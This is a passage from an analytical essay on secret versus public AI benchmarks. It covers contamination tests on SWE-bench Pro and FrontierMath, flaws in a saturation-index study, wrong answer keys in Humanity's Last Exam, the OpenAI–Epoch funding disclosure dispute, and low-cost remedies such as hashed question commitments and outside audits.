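The average gap almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.2 points, but the average odds ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.5. Judged by the odds ratio, the newer models gained no extra advantage on the public tasks after Scale published them. This is mild evidence against large-scale contamination. It doesn't rule out inflation of several points, because the commercial scores have margins of about ±6 points and the newer models used a different harness.

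The comparison also leaves out the strongest models. Morph lists a score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic reported that score itself, and Opus 5.5 is on neither of Scale's leaderboards in Morph's table.

### FrontierMath's held-out solutions

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark allows a different comparison, because one developer has seen much more of it than the others. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but 50, and was to receive only the problems for those 50. Epoch may not share any of the material with other companies without OpenAI's written permission.

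Other developers' models can therefore show how much harder or easier the 50 problems are than the 250. If an OpenAI model does much better on the 250 than on the 50, and rival models of similar ability don't, access to the solutions is a likely reason. This is the same subtraction as before, but with rival models instead of older ones.

Epoch's explanation of the arrangement gives no scores for the two groups. Even with those scores, 50 problems would be too few to detect a small gap. If a model solves half of each group, the gap between its two scores has a standard error of 7.7 points, so a single pass could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more. OpenAI also has the text of the 50 problems, so the comparison measures only the effect of having the official solutions. A smaller gap, or none, therefore wouldn't show that seeing the problems in advance is harmless.

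### Splitting a 200-question test

Our evaluator could try the same thing by publishing 100 of the 200 questions and hiding the other 100. For a model that gets 70% right, the gap between its scores on the two halves would have a standard error of 6.5 points, so the evaluator could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more.

Few leaks would produce an 18-point gap. In our earlier example, where the success rate on leaked questions rose from 70% to 95%, 72 of the 100 public questions would have to leak. If 20 leaked, the gap would be 5 points, which the evaluator would probably miss. Running the questions five times instead of once would lower the smallest gap the evaluator could reliably detect only to about 16 points, because most of the noise comes from which questions are in each half.

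Testing five older models as a baseline helps more. If they score about as well as the new model and their results correlate with its results at 0.5, comparing the new model's gap with their average gap gives a standard error of about 5 points and a threshold of 14. The comparison also removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the halves. At $50 per run, the baseline would cost $250, provided the developers still sell the older models.

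Detecting a 5-point gap without a baseline would take about 1,300 public questions and 1,300 hidden ones, which would cost $1.3 million at our assumed price of $500 each. SWE-bench Pro is one of the few benchmarks large enough to detect much smaller gaps than our evaluator could. Scale already has everything it needs to compare the benchmark's public and held-out sets. If task results were independent, that comparison could reveal a gap of about 7 points for a model that solves half the tasks.

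### The study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how long tests stay useful by measuring saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They expected public tests to saturate faster than private ones but found no meaningful difference. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) went further, listing private test sets among the safeguards with "no protective effect" once the character of the test becomes known.

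Their index compares the spread of the five best scores with the noise in those scores. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of items, then

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When the top five scores are almost equal, $R$ is close to 0 and the index $S$ is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so $R$ was 0.30 and $S$ was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first and fifth scores were 11.4 points apart, and $S$ was 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues count an $S$ of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

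The standard error in this formula is much larger than the usual one because it divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes a test with 1,000 items count as if it had about 32. LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 1,000 items in their data, had a spread of 3.9 points and an index of 0.77, classed as high saturation. With the usual formula, that spread is nearly three standard errors and the index falls almost to zero.

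To check how much this choice matters, they also calculated the index using $n$ itself. The order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band on the five-band saturation scale. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated. By its standard, our 200-question test would count as highly saturated unless the first- and fifth-ranked models were about 10 points apart.

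The comparison of public and private tests is also weak because it covered 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated. If those 29 were distributed at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four private benchmarks was among them. So even the best possible result for secrecy, with no private benchmark highly saturated, would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard for significance. The researchers compared the full index rather than a yes-or-no classification, which gives somewhat more information, but four private tests are still too few to show that privacy has no effect.

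The study's choice of benchmarks also favours tests that developers run themselves, because most benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports from major AI companies to be included. Private tests that only an outside evaluator can run would seldom qualify, and secrecy should help those tests most.

A larger sample still wouldn't settle whether secrecy prevents contamination, because even a perfectly secret test saturates when models really learn to solve it. Akhtar and colleagues make this point, describing saturation as neutral and, on a valid test, even a sign of progress. Their clearest results were that older and smaller benchmarks tended to have higher values on the index, though the trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. This suggests that owners of private tests should also expect to replace them.

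Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the five best models all score 70% on our 200 questions, so the saturation index is 1. If one developer then trains on the leaked questions and its model rises to 85%, the spread becomes 15 points and the index falls to 0.39. The test appears to separate the best models much better, although the leak accounts for the entire difference.

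## What secrecy costs in checking and trust

Anyone who suspects a problem with a public test can read the questions, but when a test is withheld, outsiders have to trust the evaluator about much more than whether the questions have leaked.

### What outsiders can do with published questions

Publishing a test lets other people repeat it to see whether they get the same scores, look for mistakes in the answer key, and judge whether a test of "legal reasoning" actually requires legal reasoning. They can also look for favouritism, such as questions from an area where one developer has concentrated its training, or a grading rule that suits one model's style.

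An evaluator who keeps the questions secret can still repeat the test alone, but that won't reveal errors in the answer key. If the key lists 17 and the right answer is 19, every run will mark 19 as wrong, and the scores will look reassuringly stable. Whoever wrote the question will also have trouble noticing the mistake.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Outsiders can find many possible errors in a test when they have its questions, as a review of Humanity's Last Exam shows. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI released this test of expert knowledge in January 2025. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, used one of its agents and a group of independent experts to review the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted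 about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29%, or about 93 questions. That is less than 4% of the exam's 2,500 public questions, but the review didn't cover 2,179 of those, so it can't provide an error rate for the whole exam.

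The exam's organisers then ran their own review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% overall. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two reviews comes from how many experts have to object. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since experts often disagree about hard questions. But at the organisers' overall rate, about 385 answers would still be disputed.

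The way the organisers selected questions probably made the problem worse. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and a question could enter the exam only if leading models failed it. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the 95 sound ones. Only 19 sound questions remain. All five faulty ones probably get through too, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Wrong keys then make up 5 of 24 questions, or 21%, instead of 5%. Our evaluator would have the same problem if it discarded every question that current models can solve.

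In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published a larger review, *HLE-Verified*. They examined all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final decision by their own specialists. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

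Some repairs may have affected only the worked solution, so these figures don't mean that 1,143 answers were wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, the two gains imply that roughly a quarter of the questions in the comparison had faulty wording or a faulty answer. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers as evidence about which questions to repair. If this made the reviewers more willing to accept an answer that models often give, scores would rise even where the original answer was right. But Zhai and colleagues published the revised data, so anyone who doubts a repair can look it up.

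Outsiders can't check the exam's hidden questions this way. Scale AI describes an additional private set "of equal quality and difficulty". If that is accurate, and the private questions went through the same review, they probably contain a similar share of mistakes. Community feedback had already helped the organisers cut the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500, but outsiders can't give feedback on questions they haven't seen.

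### The FrontierMath dispute

Secrecy can also hide who has already seen a test. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them and signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, an online post claimed that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work.

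On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". It didn't mention that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained publicly that the mathematicians had not been told who was paying. Epoch AI said it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them,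 which it later admitted was a mistake.

Epoch also had to correct the impression that it could already check OpenAI's result. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director at Epoch, as saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material and that a holdout set "unseen" by OpenAI allowed independent checks. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing that set and couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on it. So when OpenAI announced its 25.2%, nobody had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

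OpenAI denied any misuse. Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all" and had not trained on anything derived from it. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately.

Gary Marcus, the critic who later complained about early access to GPT-6 Astra, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangement with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the problems or on similar material made from them.

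*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* makes a more detailed criticism. The post calls it unlikely that OpenAI trained on the problems, since that would have spoiled a valuable test. But a developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can try many methods and keep the ones that work. For example, it could check whether a second model, trained to grade each step of a solution, can recognise good reasoning. The tested model would improve without training on any FrontierMath problem.

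One commenter on the post replied that OpenAI could have made a similar test from its own data or hired mathematicians to write one, so the access saved it a little time at most. This reasonably answers the charge that Epoch helped OpenAI build stronger models. It is less convincing on fairness, because a test OpenAI made itself would not have contained the problems later used for the headline score.

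Lucky selection alone can't explain much of that score. With 300 problems and a true success rate of 25%, the standard error is 2.5 points. If OpenAI had picked the best of 20 equally good versions whose results correlated at 0.5, the winner would have scored about 3 points too high. Training on the solutions could have produced the whole jump from 2% to 25%, but the critics presented no evidence that OpenAI did this. Outsiders still can't verify the denial, and they can't inspect the agreement because it was verbal.

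The post also complained that OpenAI hadn't said which problems o3 solved. About a quarter of the benchmark's problems were at the level of mathematics olympiads for students, so in theory a score of 25% could have come from the easiest problems alone. But Glazer had said that o3 solved problems at all three levels of difficulty. OpenAI could have prevented the misunderstanding by publishing a score for each level, without revealing any problems.

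The mathematicians had a separate grievance. Some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models, but they couldn't make that choice without knowing who was paying. At least one contributor wrote that an industry sponsor was obvious from reading between the lines. This contributor drafted an email withdrawing from the project, then decided to stay. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they begin. It now also states beside its FrontierMath results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

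### Withheld from whom

Epoch was right to call the problems unpublished, but many readers assumed this meant no AI company had them. "Withheld" is informative only if the evaluator says who lacks access, and to what. OpenAI had the text and solutions of 250 problems and was to receive the text of the other 50. Any other company whose model Epoch tests through an API receives the text of the problems but not the solutions.

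Our evaluator could cover this in a short statement: "The public has ten sample questions. Ten developers have received the text of all 200 test questions through their APIs. No developer has received the answer key, and we graded the answers on our own computer. No AI company paid for the test or could block its publication." The third sentence would be false if the evaluator had used a commercial model as the grader. Writing the statement before the test would help the evaluator notice that problem.

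An evaluator should publish its disclosure statement along with the benchmark and update it whenever somebody new gets access. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on the day of a record score, after readers had had six weeks to think of the test as independent of the AI companies.

### Private content and public design

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, including the evidence that scores track the intended ability. Their main example is the SAT. The College Board publishes detailed specifications for the exam and studies of how well scores predict university grades, including for different demographic groups. Outsiders can use these to judge the exam without seeing any current questions.

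An evaluator of AI models could publish similar evidence. If our 200 questions were about tax law, the evaluator could list how many covered each area and explain how it chose them. It could also test whether higher-scoring models make fewer mistakes on real tax returns. Compiling the list would take an afternoon, but the study of tax returns could easily cost more than the whole benchmark.

Truong and colleagues discuss objections from both sides. Supporters of full transparency argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and gives those with privileged access an advantage. They would deal with leaks by continually adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy, who would hide the scoring rules too, reply that openness encourages gaming and that repeating a test matters less than getting a true score from it.

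The compromise is hard to apply to scoring rules. Truong and colleagues want to keep content private, and they count the method of combining results as content. They also criticise Chatbot Arena because developers can optimise for its published formula. But elsewhere in the paper, they say that scoring methods should be public. Suppose one model scores 80% on coding and 60% on law, while another scores 60% and 80%. An evaluator with secret weights could rank either model first without having to explain why. It seems better to publish the weights and the general grading rule, and to hide only the details that would reveal particular answers.

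A more serious problem is that a test with a good published design can still have bad questions. Humanity's Last Exam describes how its questions were collected and reviewed. Readers of that description could have worried about the five-minute limit, but they could not have found the oganesson question. FutureHouse needed the questions and answers themselves. Publishing a test's design therefore helps outsiders judge whether it measures the right thing, but somebody independent still has to check the content.

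### Official guidance on what to share

In 2026, the AAIMES Network of government institutes published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which makes openness the default. Under its guidelines, evaluators should report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. These conflicts include the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which Epoch left out in November 2024.

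The guidance also lists material that evaluators may need to withhold, including dangerous information (such as how to make a weapon), methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators who withhold dangerous information should explain how they created and checked the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples.

The public would see enough to understand the results. Governments and independent oversight bodies could see more under suitable controls, and developers might receive full findings so that they can fix faults. Sharing full findings with developers works well for a dangerous weakness but badly for an ordinary benchmark. If our evaluator told a developer which 60 of the 200 questions its model had failed, the developer would know what to work on before the next test.

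The network says that how much of a test to withhold is still an open question, but that only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce contamination. This supports publishing a handful of sample questions rather than half the test.

A companion guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, recommends that evaluators record the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and any grading model, in addition to the settings we listed earlier. It also recommends preregistration, which means writing down and approving the planned tests before running them. This stops an evaluator from trying several settings and reporting only those that produce the most striking ranking. The guide does not specify which of its recommendations a poorly funded evaluator should put first.

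### What a cryptographic fingerprint proves

An evaluator can prove that it didn't change the questions after seeing the results, even while they remain secret. The method uses a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that identifies the software in an enclave. For each question $q_i$ with answer $a_i$, the evaluator picks a long secret random number $r_i$ and computes

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, a_i)$$

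in the same notation as the enclave's chain of fingerprints. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes all 200 fingerprints somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later changes. When it retires a question, it publishes the question, the answer and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint. If it matches, the evaluator had fixed that question and answer before the test began, because finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

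The random number is essential because developers receive the questions during the test. Without it, a developer given a question with four possible answers could quickly compute the fingerprint for each answer and identify the correct one by checking which fingerprint matched the published list.

Matching fingerprints rule out one kind of favouritism, in which an evaluator changes an answer because a preferred model got it wrong. They don't prove that the answer was right, that the evaluator used the question in the test, or that no developer had bought a copy beforehand. The dispute over FrontierMath could have happened even with matching fingerprints. An evaluator could also publish fingerprints for 400 questions and report results for only the 200 that suit one model, so it should state in advance that the score will use every question on the list.

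An evaluator that discovers a wrong answer in the key after the test can still correct it openly by publishing a new fingerprint with a note that one answer has changed, and reporting the scores under both versions.

### Checking the questions without publishing them

An outside expert who promises confidentiality can check for the mistakes that fingerprints miss. At the $100 an hour we assumed earlier, one hour on each of the 200 questions would cost $20,000, and checking a random 40 would cost $4,000. The smaller check gives only a rough error rate. If the expert found four wrong answers among the 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. A reader could still judge from that whether the answer key is mostly sound, and the evaluator could decide whether to pay for a full check.

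The expert should choose the 40 questions at random from the list of fingerprints, so that the evaluator can't hand over only its best questions. The report should name the expert and state who paid. The expert must also keep the questions and answers out of commercial chatbots.

Publishing sample questions raises a similar selection problem. If our evaluator writes ten good questions specially for the public, they may be clearer than the 200 used in the test. It would be more honest to write 210 questions, draw ten at random before the test and publish those. If 10% of the answer keys were wrong, the ten samples would have about a 65% chance of including at least one mistake, which readers might find.

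Publishing retired questions allows the most thorough check, but the mistakes come to light only after people have used the scores. If readers found five wrong answer keys among 50 retired questions, the evaluator should expect about 15 more among the remaining 150. With every model's answers on file, it could at least correct the old results by regrading them, without paying for new API calls.

The saved answers can also expose mistakes in the answer key before publication. If eight of the ten models give the same answer and the key has a different one, the evaluator should recheck the key without looking at which models would gain. This method finds only mistakes that make models look worse than they are. It misses mistakes that the key and the models share, so it can't replace a human check of randomly chosen questions.

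### What one person can afford

The table estimates the cost of these remedies for a single person with 200 questions. It uses the earlier assumption of five hours' work, or $500, for each new question.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of funding, ownership and access | Shows possible conflicts of interest | An hour or two |
| Fingerprints published before the test | Shows whether questions or answers changed | About an hour |
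| Rechecking keys that most models contradict | Finds some wrong answers | A few hours |
| Ten randomly chosen samples | Let readers judge form and difficulty | 50 hours, or $5,000 |
| Outside check of 40 random questions | Gives a rough error rate | $4,000, or an exchange of work |
| Replacing and publishing 50 questions a year | Lets anyone check the retired questions | 250 hours a year, or $25,000 |

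Anybody who can afford to run the test can afford the first three. An outside check costs $4,000, more than the $2,500 bill for the models' answers, and a hobbyist probably can't afford it. Two evaluators who know the same subject could instead check 40 of each other's questions, which would take each of them about 40 hours and no money. They would have to trust each other with the answers, and should disclose the exchange.

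Replacing 50 questions a year is unrealistic for most people working alone. They can instead keep the test closed for as long as it is useful and publish everything when they stop running it, including the random numbers and the models' saved answers. Other people could then check all 200 fingerprints, correct any wrong keys and regrade the ten models without buying any tokens.
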